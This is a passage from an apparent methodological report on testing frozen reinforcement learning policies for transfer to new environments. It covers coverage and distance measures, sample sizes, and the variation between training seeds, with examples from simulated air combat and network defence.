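The words "in every condition" matter too, because a claim about the average would also have to state how often each condition occurs. The average depends on those frequencies, as in the network defence example.

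The claim sets a level of performance in the target environment, not a limit on the transfer gap. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, note that a small loss relative to the source does not show that a policy performs well in the target. A policy that survives 40 per cent of engagements in the simulator and 38 per cent in the aircraft has a transfer gap of only 2 percentage points, but it still fails to survive most engagements.

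The confidence figure determines how many engagements the tester has to run. Suppose the tester wants to estimate the average score in each of N conditions to within a margin m, with a probability of at least 1 − β that all N estimates are that accurate. According to a formula that Cho and colleagues give, it is enough to run

n = 2σ² ln(2N/β) / m²

independent episodes in each condition. Here σ describes the spread of the results, and a tester can use 0.5 when each result is simply survival or loss. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, one condition needs 738 engagements. Fifty conditions need 1,521 each, or about 76,000 in total. If the policy then survives at least 90 per cent of the engagements in every condition, the result supports the claim of 85 per cent.

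This confidence accounts only for chance variation in the test runs. If the simulated missile turns more slowly than the real one, a million engagements give a very precise estimate of the agent's performance against the simulated missile rather than the real one.

### The developer's records

A tester can run the frozen policy without knowing its origin, but must then guess where it is likely to fail. Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, suggest that testers would need fewer samples if they had access to the model, fewer still with the training algorithm and data, and fewer again with the engineering models of the whole system. Their project set out to investigate these hypotheses but did not confirm them. In their own trials, they used an existing object detector without knowing how it had been tested, so they could not tell how well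 that testing matched their mission and had to test the detector further.

For a reinforcement learning agent, the contract should require at least the following records.

| Record | What a tester cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Simulator version and settings | That the test simulator is independent of the training simulator, so that a good score is not partly skill at exploiting an error they share |
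| Randomisation ranges, and how often each value occurred | That a test condition was new to the policy |
| Reward, with every change made during development | That a high return means mission success |
| Training opponents | That the policy can handle an opponent it has not met |
| Training seeds and the number of runs | That the same recipe would produce a similar policy again |
| Discarded policies and their scores | That the delivered policy's score is more than good luck |

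The randomisation ranges are especially important because they affect what a test measures. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) treats zero-shot transfer as a comparison between the distributions of conditions in training and in evaluation. A test with a sensor delay of 100 milliseconds checks whether the policy copes with a familiar delay if training covered 0 to 150 milliseconds, but it checks whether the policy can extrapolate if training stopped at 60 milliseconds.

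Researchers often report results for conditions inside and outside the training range separately. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), the agent trains on 20 sampled conditions, and the evaluation adds 20 from inside the training range and 20 from outside it, with ten episodes in each. A defence tester could copy that division but not the paper's summary score, the interquartile mean, because it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, and a weapon's failures would be in the worst quarter.

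The seeds matter when the claim is about the training procedure rather than a single policy. Cho and colleagues treat all the policies that one training procedure might produce, from different seeds or stopping points, as a set, and measure the worst loss within it. For a claim about policy 4.2 alone, the set has one member. But if the contract lets the developer retrain whenever intelligence on the missile changes, the claim is about the training procedure, and one good policy from one seed is weak evidence for it.

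Discarded policies matter because the highest of several test scores tends to overstate how well the chosen policy performs. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that would all survive 80 per cent of engagements in the long run, tests each in 100 engagements, and delivers the one with the highest score. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent on average. A tester who sees only that score would conclude that the policy meets the 85 per cent requirement. New engagements with the delivered policy would correct the error, and the tester could have anticipated it from a record of the other 19.

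### Counting the combinations that training missed

Once the training conditions are recorded, a tester can compare them with the conditions in the target environment. One way to do this is combinatorial coverage, a method from conventional software testing. As Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, most software failures depend on one or two parameters, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. Testers can therefore concentrate on small combinations of conditions, since they could never test every complete scenario. Even small combinations are easy to miss. Kuhn and colleagues' method was first applied to a set of nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written by judgement for a NASA spacecraft, and the set did not contain every pair of values.

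A t-way combination, in the sense used here, is a particular choice of values for t factors. "Launch from the rear, with a long sensor delay" is a two-way combination, or pair. If T is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the target and S the set that occurred in training, the uncovered share is

|T \ S| / |T|

where T \ S means the combinations in T that are not in S, and the bars mean the number of combinations in a set.

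For example, an environment might have three factors with three values each: launch direction (front, side, rear), sensor delay (short, medium, long) and jamming (none, light, heavy). There are three ways to choose two factors and nine pairs of values for each choice, so 27 pairs are possible. In the target environment, jamming slows the sensors, so light jamming never occurs with a short delay and heavy jamming occurs only with a long one. That rules out three pairs and leaves 24.

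The developers trained the policy without any launches from the rear, so training omitted the three pairs of "rear" with a delay and the three pairs of "rear" with a level of jamming. They used long delays only when there was no jamming, so training omitted two more pairs, long delay with light jamming and long delay with heavy jamming. Training therefore omitted eight of the target's 24 pairs, an uncovered share of 33 per cent.

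The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. Six of the eight are missing because there are no rear launches. Kuhn and colleagues recommend filtering out any missing combination that contains a smaller missing one. Here, that leaves one missing value and two missing pairs. The developers could fix all three by changing a few of the simulator's settings.

The percentage also depends on the size of the combinations. The results below are for the same two environments and assume that training included every triple that its own pairs allow.

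| Size of combination | In the target | Never in training | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Pairs | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| Triples | 18 | 10 | 56% |

A contract that requires "at least 80 per cent coverage" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the size of the combinations, the factors and the bins. Sensor delay, for example, is continuous, and dividing it into ten bins would probably reveal gaps that three bins would hide. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) write in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing for learned systems depends on how testers model the inputs and their values. If nobody lists humidity as a factor, the coverage figure will not count untested combinations involving humidity as missing.

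The early coverage measures also record only whether a combination is present, although learning depends on how often it appears, as Lanus and Freeman (2025) note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. One rear launch in a million training episodes would count as full coverage of that value, but the agent may learn nothing from so rare a case, as with the false goals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

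### The California aircraft images

The main evidence that coverage can predict transfer comes from satellite pictures of California. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced the coverage measure for comparing machine learning datasets, and Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, describe the California case in detail. The case tests an image classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent, on whether it can tell if a picture 20 pixels square contains an aircraft. It uses 21,151 pictures from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California.

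The pictures came with almost no information about how they were taken, so the researchers calculated 12 features from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each feature into three bins. Pairing one feature's bin with the picture's correct label, "aircraft" or "no aircraft", gives 72 possible pairs. The northern pictures contain 67 of them and the southern pictures 60.

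A network trained on the southern pictures classified 98 per cent of southern pictures correctly but only 92 per cent of northern ones. A network trained on the northern pictures showed no such drop when tested on southern ones, even though the southern training set was about twice as large. Coverage may explain the difference, since 8 of the 67 northern pairs (12 per cent) never occur in the south, while only 1 of the 60 southern pairs (2 per cent) never occurs in the north.

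The result is neat, but it covers only two transfers between one pair of datasets, so any measure that gives different values in the two directions had an even chance of ranking the transfers correctly.

Ahamed and colleagues also added northern pictures with uncovered combinations to the southern training set. Adding 395 such pictures, chosen by four-way combinations, raised accuracy in the north to 96.5 per cent, compared with 94.9 per cent for 395 random northern pictures. But the comparison favours the targeted pictures, because the researchers moved every northern picture with an uncovered combination from the test set into training, which left only familiar combinations to test. The random selection left most of the unfamiliar pictures in the test set. Even so, random northern pictures produced more than half of the improvement.

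Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, later studied six other public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, and found that the measure's usefulness varied considerably between them. They also reversed the calculation and measured the share of training combinations that the test data lacked, because this had correlated better with error. However, part of that correlation may come from sample size. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes, and a small group of misclassified examples will lack many training combinations simply because it is small.

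### Transfer distance

Coverage treats a condition that makes up half of all training episodes the same as one that occurred once. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, use a measure that accounts for frequency. They define transfer distance as any function that takes the source and target probability distributions and returns a number for how far apart they are. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this number to be useful, because a model's error in the target is, loosely, at most its error in the source, plus the distance, plus a constant that depends on the model's complexity.

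One distance they use is the Hellinger distance. If a condition i has probability pᵢ in the source and qᵢ in the target, then

H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If 90 per cent of missiles come from the north and 10 per cent from the south in training, but half come from each direction in the target environment, the distance is 0.32. Both environments could still cover every pair of conditions, in which case coverage would show no difference between them.

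Cody and colleagues first applied the method to a hydraulic actuator, the kind of device that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. A classifier used sensor readings to label the actuator healthy or damaged. It was right 98 per cent of the time on the actuator that supplied its training data. After engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did little better than guessing. The researchers reduced each reading to two numbers, fitted one smooth distribution to the readings from before the rebuild and another to those from after it, and calculated the distance between the two distributions. The distance was 0.22 when the actuator was healthy and 0.54 when it was damaged.

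That difference is a problem for predicting failure, because crews repair a unit when it breaks, so a unit in service usually supplies only healthy readings. An engineer measuring the distance in the field would have obtained the reassuring 0.22. The estimates also became stable only after at least 300 to 350 samples from the rebuilt actuator.

The second experiment was closer to a military mission. Cody and colleagues trained a network to find aircraft in pictures of Southern California and then used it on pictures of Northern California, apparently from the same collection as in the coverage study. Here they measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. The average distance was 5.60 between two samples of southern pictures and 5.97 between southern and northern samples. From this they would have predicted a slight drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell from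 about 98 to about 85 per cent, so the error rate rose roughly sevenfold. They write that such a difference is large enough to count as failure in a critical application.

The distance therefore predicted the direction of the change but not how serious it would be. It was better at separating individual successes from failures. By this measure, northern aircraft that the network missed were about twice as far from the southern ones (1.99) as those it found (0.94). But calculating these figures requires knowing which aircraft the network missed, which a commander deciding whether to deploy the system would not yet know.

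Ahamed and colleagues' network lost 6 percentage points between south and north, while Cody and colleagues' network lost 13. If the two studies did use the same pictures, something about the networks or their training caused the larger loss, and any measure that compares only the data would miss it.

### Large differences that do no harm and small ones that do

An agent can be sensitive to some differences and not others, even more so than a classifier. There is good evidence that a big change in the environment may not affect the policy at all, while a tiny one may make it fail.

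Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, transferred a control policy from one pendulum to others whose mass and length ranged from a tenth to ten times the original values. They rescaled the policy's inputs and outputs using the ratios that govern the motion, such as the motor's greatest torque divided by the torque of gravity. The policy performed as well as before whenever these ratios matched those of the original pendulum, even when a distance based on kilograms and metres would have been large.

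Pascoa and colleagues also define a distance based on the ratios themselves, which is much better suited to the problem but can also mislead. Giving the pendulum a stronger motor increased this distance but did not change the policy's score, because the policy never used the extra torque.

Cho and colleagues prove a more extreme version by constructing two environments that differ as much as possible in what happens after one state. A policy that never enters that state performs equally well in both. Similarly, a simulator could be completely wrong about how an aircraft recovers from a spin without affecting the performance of a policy that never puts the aircraft into a spin.

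*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* provides a set of test environments in which a small difference can cause failure. Changing a single factor from +1 to −1 reverses the effect of the agent's actions, so a policy that works for one sign is typically wrong for the other. On an aircraft, this could happen if one manufacturer's software treats a positive pitch command as "nose up" and another's treats it as "nose down".

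Both measures could miss this reversal. The uncovered share is zero if the tester has not listed the sign of the command as a factor, and if the tester has listed it, the reversed sign is only one missing value among many. Transfer distance might also miss it, because human pilots would compensate for the difference, and the speeds, heights and turns recorded on the two aircraft would look almost the same.

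Symmetric distances also cannot show when transfer succeeds in one direction but fails in the other. Cho and colleagues give an example with two policies, one that always picks option A and one that always picks option B. In environment 1, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 0. In environment 2, A gives 5 and B gives 8. The largest loss in reward is 5 when moving from environment 1 to 2, for the policy that picks A, and 8 when moving from 2 to 1, for the policy that picks B. The Hellinger distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this difference, but coverage and the Kullback–Leibler divergence can.

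Neither measure is therefore good enough to pass or fail a policy, but they are more useful for deciding where to test. If eight pairs are uncovered, testers can run engagements on those eight, and a long transfer distance is a reason to run more. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish measures that compare the environments themselves from measures that compare how well agents perform in them. They suggest that performance may be the best guide, but note that testers can often calculate it only after an agent has learned in the target. A frozen policy needs no further learning, so a tester with access to the target, or to a good simulation of it, can run the policy and record its score.

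### Adding the policy to the comparison

For reinforcement learning, a tester needs two further kinds of information: which states the policy visits, and how strongly each factor affects its return.

Logs can be used to measure how often a policy enters states where the simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulator gets the drag wrong on 5 per cent of steps when the aircraft flies slowly in a tight turn, and is nearly perfect otherwise. Policy A spends 2 of the 600 steps in each engagement in such turns, and policy B spends 200. Policy A meets a simulator error about once in ten engagements, while policy B meets about ten in every engagement. Any distance between the simulator and the real aircraft is the same for both policies, but policy B's test results deserve much less trust, especially since small errors can compound over an episode.

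Testers should therefore calculate coverage from the states in the logs as well as from the scenario settings, because the settings fix only how an engagement starts. A logged state might combine low speed, a missile within two kilometres and a lost sensor track. The same policy may reach other states in the target, so testers can also run it in a simulator with the target's settings and look for combinations that occur only in those runs.

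To find out how strongly each factor affects the return, the tester freezes the policy, changes one factor at a time and records the survival rate. Cho and colleagues use such results to calculate the largest loss per unit of change within a given range. Dividing the acceptable loss by this rate gives the change that the policy can tolerate. If survival falls by at most 0.1 percentage points per millisecond of extra delay, and a loss of 5 points is acceptable, the policy can tolerate 50 extra milliseconds, provided this is within the range tested. If survival falls by at most 0.02 points per 100 metres of altitude, the whole 7,000-metre span of the envelope reduces it by at most 1.4 points. A 60-millisecond difference in delay between two environments is then more worrying than a difference of several kilometres in altitude.

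These rates are estimates. Cho and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of runs can guarantee that the true rate is not higher, because performance may drop sharply between two tested values. They increase their estimates by 10 per cent and check them in additional conditions. This is sensible, but the 10 per cent margin is a choice and would not cover a sudden collapse in performance. A rate is also meaningless for a factor with only two values, such as the sign of a command, so the tester has to try both. Changing one factor at a time misses harm that arises only from a combination, such as long delay with heavy jamming. The list of uncovered pairs is a good place to start looking for such combinations.

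Lanus and Freeman describe a more thorough way of finding which factors affect a classifier's performance. Researchers leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its performance on test examples with and without that combination. For one set of satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the steepest viewing angle affected neither.

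Doing the same for a policy would take 135 complete training runs, because each of the 27 pairs in the example above would have to be left out in turn, with five seeds each time to average out chance. Retraining would show which conditions the recipe needs in order to produce a good policy, which is useful to the developer. But the written claim is about policy 4.2, so testing it means keeping that policy frozen and varying the factors around it to find what it can tolerate.

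## Testing one policy in many environments

The most direct way to find out whether a policy transfers is to run it, unchanged, in many environments. Testers can put the results in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each test environment. The survival rates below are invented figures for the missile-evading agent.

| Policy | Light fighter | Heavy fighter | Heavy fighter, late warning |
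|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the light fighter | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| Trained on both fighters | 87% | 85% | 48% |
| Script that always turns away from the missile | 60% | 59% | 30% |
| Random actions | 8% | 8% | 7% |

The policy trained on the light fighter loses 20 points in the heavy one and another 35 when the missile warning comes late. The script saves both aircraft about equally often, so the heavy fighter is no harder to save, and the 20-point loss is a failure to transfer. But a late warning also halves the script's survival rate, so added difficulty that no training could fully overcome probably accounts for much of the 35-point loss.

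The table should include results for random actions, because an agent can succeed through the actions its designers made available, with little help from training. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested agents that edit the record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classifies the program as harmless. Agents that chose their edits at random achieved much of what the trained agents did.

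The policies stay frozen during the test. If a policy kept learning, its score in the last column would depend on what it had learned in the others, and the row would describe several policies. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, let one agent practise for 150 episodes on an unfamiliar network before they scored it. It then won 40 per cent of its episodes. This result is useful if the agent will have time to practise, but it does not show how the agent would have done without practice on that network. A fine-tuned policy likewise needs its own row.

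Testers should also keep some environments hidden from the developer. If developers know that the heavy fighter is in the test, they can add it to the training. That is fine when the contract calls for the heavy fighter, but the column then no longer measures how the policy handles an aircraft nobody planned for. Even when developers act in good faith, a little information about the test gets into the policy each time they see a test score and then adjust the reward or choose another training run. Once developers have fixed a failure, the environment that exposed it is no longer an unseen test, so testers need a reserve of hidden environments for the next round.

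### Inside and outside the training range

As the sensor delay example showed, the same test can be familiar to one policy and new to another. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* reports an experiment based on this point, using three learning algorithms and 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The researchers trained policies on five ranges of physical conditions, from a single fixed setting to wide variation in mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. They then tested the frozen policies in two fixed sets of 15 environments, running ten episodes in each environment.

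In one test set, body mass was within 15 per cent of its normal value. In the other, the "shifted" set, it was 15 to 30 per cent above or below normal, and the other properties were similarly far from normal. Training within 15 per cent of normal mass covered none of the shifted conditions, training within 20 per cent covered some of them, and training within 30 per cent covered them all.

A single average over familiar and unfamiliar environments can mislead because it depends on how many of each are tested. Suppose a policy survives 90 per cent of engagements in 12 environments inside its training range and 50 per cent in three environments outside it. The average over all 15 is 82 per cent. A tester could raise it to about 87 per cent, without improving the policy, by replacing two of the unfamiliar environments with familiar ones. Reporting the 90 and 50 per cent figures separately avoids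 this problem. If an environment has several factors, each may be within its training range even though training never combined those values, so the tester should check the combinations before calling the environment familiar.

These results show that a wide training range does not prove a policy is robust. Varying the training conditions helped all three algorithms on some tasks, but adding more variation did not consistently improve results further, and it made them worse for several pairs of task and algorithm. Policies whose training range included the shifted conditions did not consistently beat policies trained on a narrower range. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, policies trained on a narrow range did well even though all the shifted conditions lay outside that range.

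One likely reason is that a wide training range includes few environments like those in the test. The shifted test environments take all five properties from outside the near-normal zone. The two widest training ranges both count as covering the test. But if the properties vary independently and uniformly, only about 3 per cent of the training environments in the second-widest range have all five in the shifted zone. In the widest range, the share falls to about 0.2 per cent, because most of the training is on conditions more extreme than those in the test.

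The researchers chose the best of their training runs for these transfer results, so the figures don't represent a typical run. The tasks also involve no opponent, so an air combat policy could respond differently to wider training. A defence tester would have to build the same table for that policy to find out.

### Five aircraft in BVR Sim

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) provides such a table for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see. Every 0.4 seconds in the simulator, a policy decides whether to fire and chooses a change of heading, altitude and speed. A conventional flight controller turns the chosen change into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. Each type of aircraft has its own controller settings, because the same elevator movement affects different aircraft differently.

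Sun and Tan tested two frozen policies, one trained only on the F-16 and the other on five types of aircraft. Each policy flew each aircraft in one-on-one fights against the same scripted opponent, with 960 episodes for each combination. They ran the test once with each aircraft's own controller settings and once with the F-16's settings in every aircraft. The baseline was a script called Rule A. The table gives the percentage of fights won.

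| Policy and controller settings | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on F-16, own settings | 52.81 | 47.40 | 22.00 | 80.11 | 32.47 |
| Trained on F-16, F-16 settings | 53.13 | 24.90 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 26.04 |
| Trained on all five, own settings | 65.85 | 52.92 | 33.54 | 77.08 | 47.08 |
| Trained on all five, F-16 settings | 65.63 | 35.71 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 44.68 |
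| Rule A | 31.88 | 3.82 | 11.41 | 44.31 | 8.75 |

The policy trained only on the F-16 won 80.11 per cent of its fights in the F-22 with the F-22's settings, and none with the F-16's. Across the four aircraft it had not trained on, it won an average of 45.50 per cent of its fights with the right settings and 13.21 per cent with the wrong ones.

Chance in the test fights cannot explain a gap like that. If a policy wins a share p of its fights in the long run, the share it wins in n independent fights has a standard error of

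√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a win rate of 0.8 over 960 fights, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin is about plus or minus 2.5 points. The difference on the F-22 is 80 points. With no wins in 960 fights, the true win rate is below about 0.3 per cent at the same confidence. The F-16 column provides another check. The aircraft's own settings there are the F-16 settings, so each policy was tested twice under the same conditions. The repeated results differ by 0.32 and 0.22 points.

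The F-22 results are poor because a controller with the wrong settings does not properly carry out the policy's orders, even though an order to turn right and climb still means the same thing. Unfamiliarity with the aircraft does not explain the results either. The policy trained on all five aircraft had flown the F-22 in training, yet it won only 0.34 per cent of its F-22 fights when the controller used the F-16's settings.

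The unit under test is therefore the policy together with its controller. A tester who records only "policy 4.2 on the F-22" leaves out the controller, which can make the difference between 80 per cent and zero. Each column should name the aircraft, the controller and its settings, and an update to the controller should trigger a new test even if the policy has not changed. It also makes sense to run one column with deliberately wrong settings, since a maintenance crew could load the wrong file.

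Rule A also changes how to read the F-22 result. The F-16 policy did 27 points better in the F-22 than in the aircraft it trained on, but the script also did 12 points better there. The F-22 therefore seems to be an easier aircraft to win with in this simulator, and the 27-point gain may overstate how well the policy transferred. The average over the four unfamiliar aircraft also hides a poor result in the F/A-18, where the policy won only 22 per cent even with the right settings.

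The evidence has serious limits. Sun and Tan recovered only totals from an older experiment, so nobody can check whether the F-22 crashed or was shot down when it had the wrong settings. Some of the percentages also do not fit 960 fights. The table contains 0.34 per cent, but three wins would be 0.31 per cent and four would be 0.42, so some entries probably come from a different number of fights. This hardly matters for the F-22, because even 100 fights would give a margin of error of only 8 points, but it could matter for the smaller differences.

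Sun and Tan also do not compare results across training seeds. The policy with the wider training beat the F-16 specialist by 13 points on the F-16 itself, but without other training runs we cannot tell how much of that was luck. They ran everything in one simulator, with simplified radars and missiles, no electronic warfare and a scripted opponent, so the 80 per cent figure does not predict how the policy would perform on a real F-22. The finding about the controller is much more likely to carry over, since real aircraft also differ in how they respond to the same control input.

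### Changed networks in Beyond CAGE

The best-documented example in network defence comes from the CAGE Challenge, a public competition to build an agent that defends a simulated company network. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six agents in its second edition, and one took second place. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), they then tested all six on networks that differed slightly from the training network.

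The original network has user computers, company servers and a critical operational server. The defender can inspect a computer, remove malware, restore the machine or set up a decoy service to distract the attacker. It loses points for every computer the attacker controls and for every restoration, so the best possible score is zero. Of the two scripted attackers, one knows the network and heads straight for the critical server, while the other has to explore.

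Wolk and colleagues made three modified versions of the environment. In Scenario 3, they swapped the identities of four user computers, including their operating systems and their place on the attacker's route. In Scenario 4, they swapped two company servers. In Scenario 5, they left every computer the same but gave the attacker extra routes from the user computers to the servers. The table gives each agent's original penalty and how much it grew.

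| Agent | Original penalty | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among five ensembles | 57.1 | +191% | +202% | +25% |
| Vote among seven policies (one ensemble) | 58.6 | +155% | +213% | +26% |
| One policy, trained in stages | 69.9 | +89% | +89% | +25% |
| The same idea with a learned encoding of actions | 72.3 | +130% | +139% | +43% |
| One tuned policy | 73.4 | +30% | +126% | +1% |
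| One policy picks the action, another the target | 120.2 | +47% | +113% | −2% |

The penalties of the two agents with the best original scores grew most in Scenarios 3 and 4, though percentages exaggerate this a little because a small penalty triples more easily than a large one. The ranking also changed, so choosing a defender by its score on the original network would have been a mistake. In Scenario 3, the single tuned policy had the lowest penalty, at 95, although it had been fifth of six on the original network. The agent that took second place in the competition had a penalty of 166 and shared fourth place.

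The baseline, a simple script that responds to alerts by restoring computers, scored within a few per cent of its original result on all three networks, so the networks had not become harder to defend in general. The agents lost because what they had learned no longer applied. They received the state of the network as a string of ones and zeros in which each position belonged to a particular computer, and they learned what to do about each computer. They also learned which decoys worked on each one, which depends on its operating system. When two servers swapped places, the agents probably kept setting up decoys that no longer worked.

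However, the script's penalty was about 824, while the worst penalty for any of the six agents on a changed network was 256, so the agents were far better than the script even after a fall of 200 per cent. Wolk and colleagues consider Scenarios 3 and 4 the least realistic, since defenders usually know some facts about each of their computers. Undiscovered routes, as in Scenario 5, are more common, and the losses in that scenario were moderate.

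Changing the attacker had a similar effect. Wolk and colleagues modified the exploring attacker so that it sometimes wasted a turn by attacking a computer it already controlled. The script and the other simple baselines did better against this less efficient attacker. Five of the six trained agents did worse, by between 11 and 65 per cent, apparently because the new attacker also returned to computers it had lost, a behaviour they had never seen. The difference was only about 7 points for most of them, but it means that good results against one attacker don't guarantee good results against a weaker one.

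McFadden and colleagues built a small table of this kind with a faster copy of the same network. An agent that had always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. An agent that had always moved second dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed. The order of moves is purely a design choice in the simulator, and few testers would think to list it as a condition.

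### Renumbered networks

Network administrators routinely change the numerical addresses of computers. Ondřej and colleagues tested whether this change alone disrupts a trained agent. Their agents are simulated attackers that try to steal data from a small company network, but a defender that relies on addresses would face the same problem. The agents trained on five versions of the network that differed only in their addresses and were then tested on a sixth.

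Two agents that used a standard learning algorithm won 2 to 3 per cent of their episodes on the new addresses, while random actions won 6 per cent. Agents of the same design had won 25 and 35 per cent when trained and tested on a single version. Another agent, which used a language model's text encoder to read the state of the network, won 100 per cent of its episodes in training but none on the new addresses.

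These figures are not conclusive. The comparison between 2 and 25 per cent changes two things at once, because one agent had to learn five networks and the other only one. The agents that fell to 2 or 3 per cent also received no addresses as input, so they cannot simply have memorised them. The comparison needs the same policy's frozen score on its own five training networks. The paper gives win rates of 35 to 37 per cent during training, but a later passage describes the results on old and new addresses as similar. For the agent with the text encoder, another passage puts the win rate on familiar addresses at zero, which contradicts the figure of 100 per cent. A test table should always include each policy's score in its source environment, measured in the same way as the other scores.

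The evidence about the mechanism is better. Ondřej and colleagues ran the same network states through the text encoder with four different sets of addresses, and the encodings formed four clearly separate groups. A policy that relies on this encoder therefore receives input that looks like a different network when the addresses change. An agent that replaced addresses with descriptions, such as "a controlled computer with this service", had a 65.5 per cent win rate on the new addresses.

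The highest score, 95 per cent, came from a general-purpose language model that had no training on the task and received a written description of the situation at each step. It needed far more computing for each decision and sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. Even so, its score gives testers of network agents good reason to include a prompted language model among the baselines, because if it beats the trained policy in every new environment, the training has added little except speed.

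### What 66 studies left out

Problems like the missing source score are common. McFadden and colleagues checked 66 studies from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. The studies apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security, on subjects such as intrusion detection and network defence. Every study had at least two of the pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

The average includes pitfalls that a study only partly fell into. Counting only the clear cases gives about three pitfalls per study, based on the published percentages. Two reviewers judged each study separately and agreed on 81.5 per cent of the verdicts before discussion, which is decent for judgements of this kind. The sampled studies came from leading venues or had many citations, so obscure work does not explain the result.

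Several of the pitfalls affect whether a result will transfer. About 41 per cent of the studies used environments that were at least partly oversimplified, and 55 per cent did not fully account for how attackers and networks change over time. Half did not clearly show that the gains came from the learned policy rather than the design of the task.

McFadden and colleagues show how an easy test can mislead, using agents that look for a common flaw in web applications. They trained one agent on a mixture of applications, some of which filter out suspicious input, and another only on applications without filters. On applications without filters, the first agent found 88.5 per cent of the flaws and the second found 88.7 per cent. On applications with filters, the first found 41 per cent and the second 30 per cent. Testing only on applications without filters would have missed this difference and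 given both agents scores more than twice as high as they achieved on applications with filters.

The pitfall that matters most when reading a test table is failing to address repeated training. In 58 per cent of the studies, the researchers did not discuss multiple training runs, and in another 9 per cent they only partly covered the variation between runs.

### How many episodes

For a single frozen policy in a single environment, the number of episodes follows from the margin of error that the tester can accept. Rearranging the formula for the standard error, a 95 per cent margin of m requires about

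n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

episodes. For a policy that succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, a margin of 5 points takes 246 episodes, 2.5 points takes 984, and 1 point takes about 6,150. Halving the margin quadruples the cost. The formula that Cho and colleagues use for setting a claim is more cautious, because it does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and for 960 episodes it gives a margin of 4.4 points instead of 2.5. These numbers are affordable in simulation. Live trials are a different matter, because they rarely allow more than a handful of runs.

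Test episodes have to vary as much as real use would. During scoring, the organisers of the CAGE Challenge fixed the simulator's random seed, which determines details of how the attacks unfold. With the seed fixed, Wolk and colleagues' best agent had a 95 per cent interval of only ±0.59 points. When the researchers let the seed vary, the results spread so widely that most of their agents overlapped. Running 5,000 episodes instead of 1,000 left the spread unchanged, as expected, because more episodes give a more precise average but do not make a policy's results less variable.

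### Why more episodes cannot replace more seeds

Testing a claim about policy 4.2 alone requires only running that policy over multiple episodes. A claim such as "training on five aircraft works better than training on one" is about the training procedure, so testing it also requires training policies with several random seeds.

Suppose the tester trains K policies with different seeds and tests each in n episodes. Let s be the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates, and v the variance of the result of one episode. The standard error of the overall average is then

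√( s²/K + v/(Kn) )

Running more episodes shrinks only the term with v, so s²/K stays the same. The table below assumes that policies from the same recipe succeed about 80 per cent of the time and that their success rates differ by 10 percentage points (s).

| Policies trained | Episodes for each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 points |
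| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.6 points |

Running a hundred times as many episodes with one policy reduces the error by a tenth of a point, while spreading the original thousand episodes over 20 policies cuts it by three quarters. But each policy requires a full training run, which usually takes far more computation than the test.

Results can differ greatly between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, an influential critique from 2017, describes ten training runs with identical settings but different seeds. Splitting the runs into two groups of five produced averages so different that a standard statistical test would have indicated two different algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a later analysis in which, when there was no real improvement, comparisons based on five runs per task still found one more than half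 the time.

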